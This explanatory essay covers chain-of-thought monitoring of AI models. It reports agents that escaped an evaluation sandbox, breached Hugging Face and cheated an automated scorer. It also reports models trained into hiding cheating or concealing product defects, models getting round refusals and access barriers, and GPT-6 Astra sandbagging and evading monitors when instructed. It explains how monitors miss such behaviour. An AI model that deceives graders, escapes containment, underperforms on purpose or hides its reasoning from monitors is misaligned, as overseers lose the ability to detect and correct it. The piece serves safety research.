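Both investigations concluded that the agents were mostly trying to deceive the automated scorer and showed little interest in deceiving people. That may explain why they were so open in their reasoning. They tampered with commands but didn't seem interested in changing their written thoughts, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read those too. One agent wondered whether its thoughts were being logged. Agents that expected someone to read their reasoning might have written less, if they were able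 to. Tests of CoT controllability try to measure that ability.

OpenAI also reviewed the chains of thought and actions from millions of past runs. It found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had both become more common during the training that produced the main model behind the attack. The evidence had been in the text for weeks or months, but OpenAI didn't look for it systematically until after the breach.

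### Replaying the incident

OpenAI wasn't running its misalignment monitors on these evaluations. In August, it claimed that the chain-of-thought monitoring it had since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded system and published the result on 29 October. According to Business Today, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI believes this would have given its staff time to stop the agents.

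That alert drew on more than written reasoning. The expanded system begins with activation probes, small classifiers that check the model's internal vectors for worrying patterns. A reviewer model then reads the agent's recent conversation, including its chain of thought and tool use. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent can read the whole transcript and run code to check the evidence. On sensitive work, another stage compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

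According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, reinforcement learning runs for leading models and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go directly to the reviewer. The Hugging Face attack began in an evaluation, which is in neither group, so the probes may well have played a part in the replay. Even the reviewer sees actions alongside the reasoning. To find out how much the chains of thought contributed, OpenAI would have to replay the incident again without them.

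Some evidence suggests that the stripped-down version might do well. OpenAI also tried a reviewer that checks tool calls before they run, and in preliminary experiments it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Even earlier, on 27 June, an ordinary security tool had detected agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation in which agents were using an improvised message board, but decided they didn't need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this among several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a forum commentary, argues that any reasonable monitoring, including what OpenAI already used for its customers' traffic, would have caught the attack.

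In June, OpenAI had an alert but didn't act on it. Staff might have taken it more seriously if they had read the agents' reasoning, since agents writing that they know they are out of bounds sounds more alarming than "port scan during a hacking test". This is a plausible benefit of legible reasoning, but a replay can't test it because it measures when the alert goes off, not what people do next.

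A replay also benefits from hindsight because OpenAI built the new system after studying this incident. Diario TI, a technology news site, notes that OpenAI did the reconstruction itself and that no independent validation has appeared. METR and Redwood did spend three weeks testing OpenAI's safety systems and found several weaknesses, according to RBC-Ukraine.

A real case from September is better evidence of how quickly monitoring works. During a training run, a model exploited a misconfigured network service to reach the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. If training runs already bypassed the probes by then, the alert came from a reviewer reading the model's reasoning and actions together.

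### Rare cases, fallible monitors and missing labels

Experiments usually contain plenty of misconduct, because researchers need enough examples to measure. In deployment misconduct may be very rare, and then most of the same monitor's flags will be false alarms. One monitor in the table catches 80% of cheating and wrongly flags 10% of honest runs. If one run in 10,000 involves cheating, a million runs will contain 100 cases. The monitor will catch 80 of them and also flag 99,990 honest runs, about 1,250 for every case it catches, yet its score will still be 0.72. These false alarms are one reason to add a second, more careful investigator after the first reviewer, though each extra stage can also dismiss a real case.

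The amount of text also makes monitoring difficult. Many of the transcripts from the Hugging Face incident ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI agents to read them, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing credits. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. Short extracts from the transcripts were close to English but still hard to interpret without a lot of context.

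GPT-5.6 Sol, the model doing the analysis, was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it had lied to them but weren't confident they would have noticed. A low monitorability score is similarly ambiguous, because the reasoning may reveal little or the monitor may read it badly.

A monitor's misses are hardest to count when nobody has labelled the cases. In a hint experiment, researchers know where they put the hint, so they can count what the monitor missed. A company watching its own agents doesn't know which runs contain misconduct. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents Revealing Misalignment Risks*, a newsletter article, reports that an earlier OpenAI monitor reviewed tens of millions of runs by internal coding agents. It caught every incident that staff had reported and found others that they had missed. The monitor therefore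 did better than staff reports alone, but the comparison leaves out any misconduct that both missed.

OpenAI's newer system partly addresses this by sending the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. The sample can reveal misbehaviour that the probes missed, as long as the reviewer recognises it. If an agent misbehaves but nothing it writes or does looks suspicious, the reviewer may also miss it, and OpenAI will then count the run as a true negative.

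## What does training do to written reasoning?

To make a reasoning model, developers usually train a base model to predict text, fine-tune it on long written solutions, and then apply reinforcement learning to tasks whose answers software can check. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes this common practice. Each stage can change what the model writes down, and therefore what a monitor can use, even if the architecture stays the same.

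*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) explains why a chain of thought may not give a monitor the information it needs. Training shapes the chain of thought to help the model produce an output that scores well, but the monitor uses it for a different purpose. Suppose a bank trains its loan model to predict which applicants will repay. The training favours reasoning that leads to accurate predictions, but does nothing to make the model mention an applicant's address, even when the address decided the outcome.

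### Grading the reasoning itself

Penalising a model for writing about cheating, in order to stop it from planning to cheat, may instead teach it to cheat without saying so. With the program-repair system, a developer could run a monitor over every chain of thought and subtract points for any plan to return the five expected answers. The model could then avoid the penalty by repairing the program properly, or by returning those answers without writing down the plan. If the repair is hard, the second option may be easier to learn.

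In their 2025 work on programming tasks, Baker and colleagues also found that training a model against the monitor can teach it to keep cheating without revealing it in its written reasoning. Anwar and colleagues produced an extreme case with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They rewarded it for passing visible tests and for getting its reasoning past a monitor, then used hidden tests to check whether its programs worked. In 768 attempts at new problems, the model cheated 663 times, writing code that passed the visible tests but failed the full set. The monitor, which saw only the reasoning, flagged nine of those attempts. It also flagged three of the 105 attempts in which the model had not cheated, a slightly higher rate.

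Anwar and colleagues trained three such models and kept the one that cheated most, because they wanted a badly damaged model to repair. Their figures therefore show how severe the damage can be, but are little evidence of how often it happens.

Some developers grade reasoning on purpose. A forum post, *open weight training practices and implications for cot*, describes one that began training on checkable problems and gradually added general tasks judged by reward models (networks that score a model's work). The developer trained the chain of thought heavily against those reward models. The length of the reasoning biased their scores, and the developer repeatedly caught the model exploiting them. Findings about monitoring from a company that doesn't train on the chain of thought may not apply to models trained like this.

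### Grading by accident

OpenAI tries not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning. In May 2026 it disclosed that it had graded them by mistake in some of the training runs behind released models. The mistake affected GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two mini models, but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still expects that enough grading of this kind would damage monitorability. Anthropic also disclosed accidental grading in 2026.

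Redwood Research's outside review, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accidental grading would otherwise have caused.

These incidents make it harder to choose between models based on legibility. Two models with the same architecture can differ in whether scoring software had access to their reasoning during training. Outsiders can't tell this from the finished model, and the company may find out only after release.

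### Rewarding only the answer

A developer who keeps the scoring software away from the chain of thought still changes it. Let *x* be the task, *z* the reasoning, *o* the output and π the probability the model gives to each piece of text. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, one attempt changes the weights in proportion to

> *R*(*o*) × [ ∇ log π(*z* | *x*) + ∇ log π(*o* | *x*, *z*) ]

The reward *R* depends only on the output, but it multiplies both terms in the brackets. The first term makes the reasoning that led to a high-scoring output more likely, and the second makes the output itself more likely.

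Suppose a developer penalises final answers that admit to cheating. In one attempt, the program-repair model writes in its reasoning that it will return the five expected answers, then tells the user it has done so and loses points. In another, it cheats without mentioning it in either its reasoning or its answer, and isn't penalised. Training then makes both the candid answer and the candid reasoning less likely, even though nobody graded the reasoning. The developer can't solve this by deleting the first term, which changes the reasoning, because the model needs it to learn to reason better.

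Researchers call this spillover from output supervision. Hadida and colleagues, cited by Anwar and colleagues, report that a model that had learned to obscure its reasoning this way also did so on tasks it had not been trained on.

Rewarding correct answers can make a model's written reasoning harder to read, even without any penalty on the reasoning itself. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and another open model, QwQ, often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then returned to coherent prose for the answer. A reward that depends only on the answer does not encourage readable reasoning, so readability depends on what the model learned in earlier training. Claude models' reasoning was noticeably more legible, so outcome-based training doesn't affect all models equally.

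Text can be illegible without being meant to hide anything. A strange word may be noise that training never removed, or it may contribute to the calculation, as "vell" did in the bank's model, and a monitor can't tell which by reading it.

### Paying for brevity

Long chains of thought take time and money to generate, so developers also train models to write less. Anwar and colleagues tested the effect of this training on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They penalized length only when every attempt at a question was correct. Attempts of median length or shorter lost nothing, the longest lost a full point, and those in between lost a proportional amount. For example, if the median was 600 tokens and the longest attempt was 1,000, an 800-token attempt lost half a point.

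After 200 rounds of training on science questions, the median chain of thought in one test had shrunk from 681 tokens to 230. A language model gave each chain a single score from 0 to 4 for how easy it was to follow and how much of the necessary reasoning it contained. The average fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on science questions and from 3.87 to 3.63 on olympiad qualifying problems. The drop looks small for a cut of two-thirds in length, which suggests that much of the missing text was repetition. But the score measured only how well the text explained the answer. A remark that reveals cheating may not be needed for that explanation, so the score might not fall if the remark disappeared.

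The penalty applied to questions the model could already answer reliably. On these questions it had the least need to write out its reasoning, and overseers depend on its habit of doing so anyway. The penalty also affected hard problems, with accuracy on the olympiad qualifier falling from 77.9% to 58.8%, so it made the model worse at mathematics as well as somewhat harder to monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains are typically easier to monitor, so some loss of monitorability was to be expected.

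### Learning from what other models write

A model can learn to hide its reasoning from training on text, without any reward. Haskins and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-120B on synthetic documents for a customer-support role. The first documents taught it to conceal product defects. Later ones described a monitor that reads chains of thought and said that the model might be shut down if its reasoning revealed the concealment. None of the documents contained an example of disguised reasoning.

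When Anwar and colleagues repeated the procedure, the model denied a defect in 55.6% of the conversations where there was one, compared with 0.7% before. A monitor reading its reasoning caught only 39.5% of these denials. The model had apparently combined what it read about the monitor with the concealment it had learned from other documents.

The experiment used documents designed for the purpose, so it doesn't show that ordinary training data has this effect. But developers increasingly train on model-written text, and even if they remove every sample of deceptive reasoning, they could still leave in descriptions of how monitoring works.

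### Can a model change its reasoning on request?

A model that can shape its chain of thought at will could write one that misleads a monitor. In March 2026, researchers at OpenAI and several universities published a test of that ability called CoT-Control. The test adds an instruction about the reasoning to questions from existing benchmarks in science, general knowledge and programming. For example, the model might have to solve a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome" in its chain of thought. The model's score is the share of attempts in which it complies, so a low score is reassuring.

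According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, most of the leading models tested followed instructions about their reasoning less than 10% of the time, though they did far better with instructions about their final answers. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", used it several times, wrote "Oops I wrote 'XOR' in analysis already" and then used it four more times. When researchers told models that someone was monitoring them, compliance rose by at most about four percentage points.

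GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first model for which OpenAI published a score in a system card. It complied in 0.3% of cases when its reasoning ran to 10,000 characters, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI had accidentally graded the chains of thought of several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, but this had no visible effect on this measure.

If a model fails to avoid a word on request, that is only indirect evidence that it couldn't hide a plan. The instruction interrupts the model's usual way of working, and the model gains little by obeying. A model that had learned during training to leave out one kind of fact, much as the customer-support model had, might do so reliably and still fail CoT-Control.

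The test also needs care with length, because a longer text gives a model more chances to break the rule. Anwar and colleagues report that compliance falls with the length *L* of the reasoning roughly as

> compliance ∝ *L*^(−0.368)

Doubling the length of a chain of thought cuts compliance by about 23%, so comparing two models' compliance means little unless their chains of thought are about equally long.

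### OpenAI's study across the whole of training

The scores later rose. By September, OpenAI had reported that, on chains of similar length, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied only 1.7% of the time, while Sol (GPT-5.6) managed 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra reached 60.9%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. On 10 November 2026, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, which describes what might be driving such changes. Its authors include Korbak, who did the work while at OpenAI, and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

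They studied how four factors affect two proxies for monitorability. The first is how well a model performs without a chain of thought (CoT), which indicates how much it needs to write. The second is CoT controllability, which indicates how freely it can choose what to write.

The first is pretraining. Researchers measure a base model by its perplexity, which for a text of *N* tokens is

> perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(token | earlier tokens) )

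where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. With a perplexity of 10, the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing.

One possible reason is that people publish results without their working. A page may say that 47 times 38 is 1,786 without showing any steps. To predict "1,786", a model must either have memorised the answer or do the multiplication within a forward pass, so training it to predict such text rewards getting better at arithmetic without written steps.

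draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence for the same link and asks all leading developers to publish how their models' perplexity relates to the length of task they can do without writing. The link is a correlation, and base models with lower perplexity tend to be better in many other ways too. Still, this factor may be the hardest to avoid. A developer can decide not to grade chains of thought or penalise their length, but lower perplexity is a large part of what makes a base model better.

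Architecture, the second factor, also affects how well models reason without a chain of thought. Some architectural changes improved this ability, as the depth argument predicts for designs that do more computation in each forward pass.

The other two, reinforcement learning and model-generated data, can both increase CoT controllability, though the mechanism is less obvious. A model trained on other models' chains of thought may learn to adjust the style of its reasoning on request, just as it can adjust the style of an email. Reinforcement learning on tasks with many detailed instructions might train the model to follow instructions everywhere, including in its reasoning.

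OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that together they indicate that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. The evidence is stronger for the two measures than for monitoring itself. The findings are also better evidence of what future models will be able to hide than of what current models do hide, because a model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, and one that can rephrase its reasoning may have no tendency to mislead. Inc. Russia's account of the study, which covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, reports that in some tests models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitors.

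### Why reinforcement learning seems to work both ways

CoT-Control found that reinforcement learning with checkable answers reduced controllability by more than a factor of ten. Eight months later, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning can increase controllability.

Longer reasoning explains part of the earlier drop, since this training usually makes models write more, but it can't explain all of it. If compliance falls with length at the rate given above, reasoning would have to become about 520 times as long to cause a tenfold drop. Training must also have changed how models respond to instructions about their reasoning.

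A likelier explanation is that the two results concern different kinds of training. When the reward depends only on a correct answer to a maths problem, a model isn't penalised for ignoring an instruction about its reasoning. A model that used to follow instructions in everything it wrote may therefore stop following them in its chain of thought. Training for a commercial model can also reward brevity, following long lists of instructions and completing multi-step tasks. Some of those rewards may favour a model that can control its own reasoning.

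The brevity experiment is a small test of this idea. Before the length penalty, GPT-OSS-120B followed instructions about its reasoning 3.2% of the time. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and short reasoning, it followed them 9.1% of the time. Shorter chains alone should have raised the rate to about 4.7%, so the training roughly doubled controllability after allowing for length. This is only one run on one model, but it shows that whether training raises or lowers controllability can depend on what the developer rewards.

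The rise from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra suggests the same thing, because OpenAI compared chains of similar length. But the models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Developers could learn more by measuring controllability before and after each training stage of the same model, with separate runs for each kind of reward.

Other research on reinforcement learning is more hopeful. The title *Monitorability as a Free Gift* refers to the idea that training on checkable answers can make reasoning more monitorable without anyone aiming for it. The paper studies whether this gain carries over to other tasks. Monitorability could improve whether controllability rises or falls. For example, a model may write more informative reasoning by default while also becoming better able to alter it when it has a reason to.

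### Training the text to be informative

If training can make reasoning less informative, perhaps it can also make reasoning more informative. The direct approach is to reward a model whenever a monitor judges it correctly. Earlier researchers found only limited and inconsistent gains from this approach, and it requires developers to know in advance which kinds of misconduct to look for.

Anwar and colleagues used a signal that involves no monitor. They rewarded chains of thought that help to predict the model's own output. For each task, the model makes several attempts, and the score for reasoning *z* that led to output *o* is

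> score = (1 / length of *o*) × [ log π(*o* | *x*, *z*) − log( average of π(*o* | *x*, *z*′) over all the attempts ) ]

Suppose the loan model makes four attempts at one application and rejects it in the first. The model gives "reject" a probability of 0.9 after the reasoning from that attempt, but only 0.1 after the reasoning from each of the other three. The average is 0.3, so the score for this one-word output is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. If all four chains contained the same vague remarks about debt and the probability was 0.9 after each, the score would be log(1), or zero. Averaged over many attempts, the score estimates mutual information, which here is how much the reasoning reveals about the output beyond what the task already reveals.

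A model could raise this score with a private code, for example by starting its reasoning with "well" before every rejection. Anwar and colleagues therefore penalized the model for changing which outputs follow from a given chain of thought. They also capped the score to focus training on the least informative chains.

They tried this on the three damaged models described above. In the table, the first two rows concern the Qwen model trained against a monitor and the last two the customer-support model:

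| Measure | Damaged | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Cheating that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Defects that the model denies | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Denials that the monitor catches | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Multiplying the rates gives the share of undetected misconduct, which fell from about 85 in 100 attempts to about 17 for the Qwen model, and from about 34 in 100 conversations to about two for the customer-support model. Much of the improvement came from better behaviour, although the training never rewarded correct code or honest answers. When the damaged Qwen model had to continue from the repaired model's reasoning, it solved 47.6% of the problems, compared with 12% from its own. The repair had mostly taught the model to write reasoning that already led to working code.

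The monitor was still poor at detecting the Qwen model's remaining cheating. Its false-alarm rate after repair was 3.9%, which gives a score of about 0.36 on the measure used in *Monitoring Monitorability*. Flagging half the attempts at random would score 0.25. Without the penalty on private codes, the monitor caught 54.5% of cheating, but it flagged 20.1% of the other attempts, and the model produced working code less than half as often.

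The results for shortened reasoning are more mixed. On science questions, the training restored 56% of the lost monitorability while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. It restored 42% on general-knowledge questions and 24% on olympiad problems, both less than the "most or all" claimed in the paper's summary. One table also gives the repaired model an average score of 3.465 on science questions, slightly below the 3.480 that the main text gives for the same model before repair. Anwar and colleagues may have scored the two sets differently, but readers can't confirm the recovery from the published averages.

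They also applied the method to undamaged models. On three sets of harmful requests, two monitors became 3 to 11 percentage points better at predicting from a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning whether its response would be safe. Another test measured whether any passage in the reasoning changed the probability of the final answer. On ethical dilemmas, the share of chains with such a passage rose from 15% to 18%. This is weak evidence that the reasoning had more effect on the answer, because the chains also nearly doubled in length and the margins of error overlap.

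### Could a model learn only to look monitorable?

Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that a model might learn to write reasoning that looks easy to monitor while keeping the ability to hide things when it matters, and they say no training objective can rule this out. In their forum summary, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) point out that the method at least avoids training against a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool.

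The researchers tested for this problem by running CoT-Control on the model with shortened reasoning. Adjusted for length, the model followed instructions about its reasoning 6.1% of the time before the repair and 6.0% or 7.0% after it, depending on how strictly the training limited changes to its behaviour. The repair restored some of the model's informative reasoning and did not clearly increase its ability to control that reasoning, though this ability remained above the original 3.2%.

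The objective rewards reasoning that predicts the output, even if the reason it gives is false. The loan model could satisfy it by writing "I will reject this application because of the applicant's debts" every time it rejects someone for their address. An auditor would then learn the decision in advance but get the wrong reason for it. The method should therefore work best where the misconduct is visible in the output, as when a program returns five stored answers, and it gives less protection where the output is acceptable in itself and only the motive is wrong.

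The method also trains the chain of thought directly, which Korbak and colleagues had warned about. But rewarding informative reasoning is more promising than penalizing alarming reasoning, because it doesn't penalize a model for writing that it intends to cheat. Anwar and colleagues have not yet tested whether the gains survive further training or renewed pressure to evade a monitor. Until someone does, a developer who used the method would have to remeasure monitorability after every later stage of training.

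## What happened when a leading model adopted recurrent depth?

The looped models that researchers had described in detail by the summer of 2026 had a few billion parameters at most, so they were a poor guide to how looping would affect oversight of a leading model. The first prominent case was GPT-6 Astra, in which OpenAI looped some of the layers, according to press reports. OpenAI also changed how it trained the model, and Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The public argument focused on the loops because news of them came out two days before OpenAI published its measurements.

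### The leak, the reply and the launch

The Information broke the story on Tuesday 1 September 2026 in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. According to Hashim, an unnamed source "with knowledge of Astra's development" told the publication that OpenAI was using recurrent depth.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that if this was true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry", as Kahn (2026) reported in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*. However, the July 2025 position paper had not ruled out any architecture.

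Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had just helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Kokotajlo, whose *AI 2027* scenario depended on a more extreme version of the same decision, swore. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, was more cautious. According to *New Reasoning Technique in OpenAI’s Astra Model Alarms AI Safety Experts*, he did not know whether Astra's chain of thought would be much harder to monitor than that of earlier models. He worried that OpenAI could later increase the recurrence enormously and destroy monitorability.

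Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded on the Wednesday in a post quoted by the technology news site TNW (2026): "I want to prevent a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting." He said that the computational depth of OpenAI's current frontier model was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", and promised to share more about the architecture later. He also expected chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder, but for reasons that did not depend on architectural changes.

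Some of the reporting was confused. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch article that described recurrent depth as letting a model work outside the sequential thinking of most reasoning models. Kahn wrote that part of Astra's chain of thought would no longer be in natural language. Neither is true of an ordinary looped transformer, which runs its loops one after another and still writes its whole chain of thought as text, with more computation for each word.

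OpenAI launched Astra on Thursday 3 September. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published that day, the company announced that the model was better aligned than Sol but that its monitorability had decreased. By publishing this result, OpenAI did one of the things asked for in the 2025 position paper, which Pachocki and researchers from Redwood had signed. But the public had learned about the architecture from a leak.

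### What OpenAI has confirmed

OpenAI's chief scientist made the depth comparison publicly, but the use of recurrent depth is less certain. Hashim and Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* both pointed out that Pachocki did not deny it. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him back to Pachocki's post. Kahn reports that several OpenAI researchers complained about the coverage because the company had limited how far it used looping. Their complaint comes close to an admission, but we have only a reporter's paraphrase of it.

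OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions "any architectural changes" in its discussion of monitorability but does not describe them there. Six days after the launch, Raschka was still writing about "architecture rumors" in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026). Outsiders did not know how many layers Astra looped, how often, or whether any vectors passed from one token's loops to the next. The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* infers from Pachocki's figure that OpenAI probably kept the number of loops below the practical maximum.

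### Twice the depth of GPT-4

Made-up numbers make Pachocki's argument easier to test. OpenAI never published GPT-4's layer count, but suppose it was 120, the guess Scott Alexander used in his September post on Astral Codex Ten. Astra could then perform up to 240 layers' worth of computation per token. Suppose also that a harmful plan takes 2,400 dependent steps, that each layer can do one of them, and that no shortcut exists.

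| Design | Steps per token | Forward passes needed | Intermediate results in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 layers, run once | 120 | 20 | 19 |
| 240 different layers, run once | 240 | 10 | 9 |
| 120 layers, run twice | 240 | 10 | 9 |
| 120 layers, run 20 times | 2,400 | 1 | 0 |

When a developer doubles a model's depth, the overseer loses about half of the intermediate results, whether the extra depth comes from loops or new layers. Developers have been adding layers for years without any outcry. As Alexander put it, a rival could have built an ordinary 180-layer model the day before and nobody would have complained. At equal depth, the looped model may even be less worrying, because it reuses existing layers, whereas new layers add room for knowledge and new ways of thinking.

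Doubling a model's depth isn't unusual either. Alexander points out that OpenAI had already gone from 48 layers in GPT-2 to 96 in GPT-3, without any loops.

This is a good answer to the claim that Astra reasons in neuralese, but a weaker description of what changed, because GPT-4 is an odd model to compare with. GPT-4 came out before OpenAI began training models to produce long chains of thought, and the people who had to monitor Astra were used to monitoring GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol had 100 layers, going to 240 would be a large increase in one generation. OpenAI has not published the depth of any of the three models, so outsiders can't check.

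The comparison could also miss the memory-saving shortcut that lets a looped model's hidden computation grow with every token. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* raises this objection to the public reassurances about Astra. The written tokens in such a model could be filler, since they would only have to provide time for the hidden reasoning. Whether the objection applies to Astra depends on how OpenAI runs the model.

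The critics' main worry is the last row of the table, in which the model carries out the entire plan without writing anything. Getting there by adding layers would take about twenty times as many parameters, while looping would add none. A developer can't just run a trained model for more loops, because the looped model Ouro did much worse when it ran more loops than it had trained with. Looping that many times would also take about twenty times as much computation per token. Alexander argues that this is what limits looping for now, since computation used for extra loops can't go into writing more tokens, and he guesses that OpenAI found the best balance at two to four loops. If so, the limit is commercial and could move as hardware gets cheaper or as researchers find better ways to train deep loops.

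Alexander also asked Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's models, how much capability looping might add. It estimated that doubling a model's depth with loops would gain 0.03 of a generation, compared with 0.25 for doubling the real layers, where one generation is the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. These figures are a chatbot's guess, not measurements. Hashim thinks the technique is commercially valuable because it gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. If the guess is anywhere near right, though, OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by giving up very little capability.

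Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Hashim reports that some people saw any such step as "crossing the Rubicon" because they wanted a norm against companies giving up monitorability for performance. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, accepted in *Astra is hard to monitor* that Astra used only a little recurrence. He still feared a race to the bottom, including one set off by a false belief that OpenAI had already joined it. Pachocki feared the same thing, but he and his critics disagreed about whether the looping or the alarm over it was more likely to start the race.

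### Better behaviour, less to read

OpenAI tested Astra and Sol side by side, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests. In every row, a lower figure is better for an overseer.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked a planted, off-limits system during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a refusal by an automated reviewer | 5% | 0% |
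| Tried to get round a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Caused harm in simulated office work, without a policy on when to ask the user | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Serious flags in 54,218 replayed coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Followed instructions about its chain of thought, at 750 to 1,250 tokens | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Length of maths problem solved without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

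The first five rows describe how the models behaved, and Astra did better on all five. The last two describe what Astra could do if it had something to hide.

OpenAI measured monitorability with the tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*, using Sol as the monitor. When the monitor read only the chain of thought, it did worse on Astra than on Sol for most reasoning lengths. At a medium reasoning setting, it scored lower on Astra on almost every test. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less. Its chains of thought were often short, and more of them were empty or nearly empty than Sol's. When OpenAI compared long chains of equal length, most of the difference disappeared.

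The larger gap matters more in practice, because an overseer has to work with whatever the model writes at the setting people use. The comparison at equal length shows whether the text itself has become less informative, and on some tests it had. In one test, the prompt included a patient's opinion about a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave grounds that looked independent of that opinion. In another, Astra tended to describe cheating on a programming task as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol said more openly that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI called Astra's wording "mildly euphemistic" and did not take it as proof of deliberate concealment.

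Monitors that saw only actions and outputs did better on Astra than on Sol. In two tests this was a real improvement, because Astra's answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. In a third, where the task was to leak confidential figures, monitors did better only because Astra hid the figures less skilfully. These gains did not make up for what was lost in the chain of thought, since a monitor that saw everything also scored lower on Astra at most of the lengths tested.

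AISI could still generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, but found its style more compressed than Sol's, with more unclear phrases. It also had preliminary evidence that the reasoning became less legible in later turns of a long task.

### More control over the text

In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, OpenAI had called it reassuring that earlier models lacked control over their reasoning. When their chains of thought were of similar length, Astra followed instructions about its reasoning nearly four times as often as Sol. Astra's rate was higher on all three sets of questions and all eight kinds of instruction that OpenAI reported. On AISI's own version of the test, Astra scored 93% and Sol scored 48%.

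OpenAI gives two examples of the change. In the first, the models were told to alternate capital and small letters while solving a physics problem. GPT-5.5 used much of its reasoning to discuss whether to comply, and then didn't. Astra alternated the letters from the start and got the right answer. In the second, Astra was told to think about anything except a trivia question. It described sunlight crossing a wooden desk and then answered the question correctly. The question probably needed no written reasoning, so this example is not evidence that Astra can hide a long calculation. But the text alone would have given a monitor no information about how Astra arrived at its answer.

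OpenAI also instructed Astra to misbehave without getting caught. Astra could deliberately underperform on a test while hiding this from a monitor looking for it, and in staged sabotage tasks it sometimes avoided triggering the most urgent kind of alert. Monitors that could see its actions usually did much better than those that read only its reasoning. In one experiment, Astra wrote much less after OpenAI merely told it that a monitor was reading its chain of thought, and some of those runs contained no written reasoning.

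However, when a side task was hard enough to need written reasoning, Astra could not do it without the monitor detecting it, as the depth argument predicts. OpenAI found no sign that the model could hide such reasoning in unrelated text, and concluded that the danger may be largely confined to tasks that Astra can do without written reasoning. It is therefore important to know how many such tasks there are.

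### Half an hour of mathematics in one pass

AISI based its estimate on competition maths problems that a model has to answer immediately. It measured a problem's difficulty by how long a person would need to solve it, then estimated the difficulty at which each model succeeds half the time. This was 3.6 minutes for Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra, 8.6 times as long. OpenAI also found that, with reasoning switched off, Astra could do a much wider range of tasks than earlier models, including some that require an immediate number and so leave no room to write out the working.

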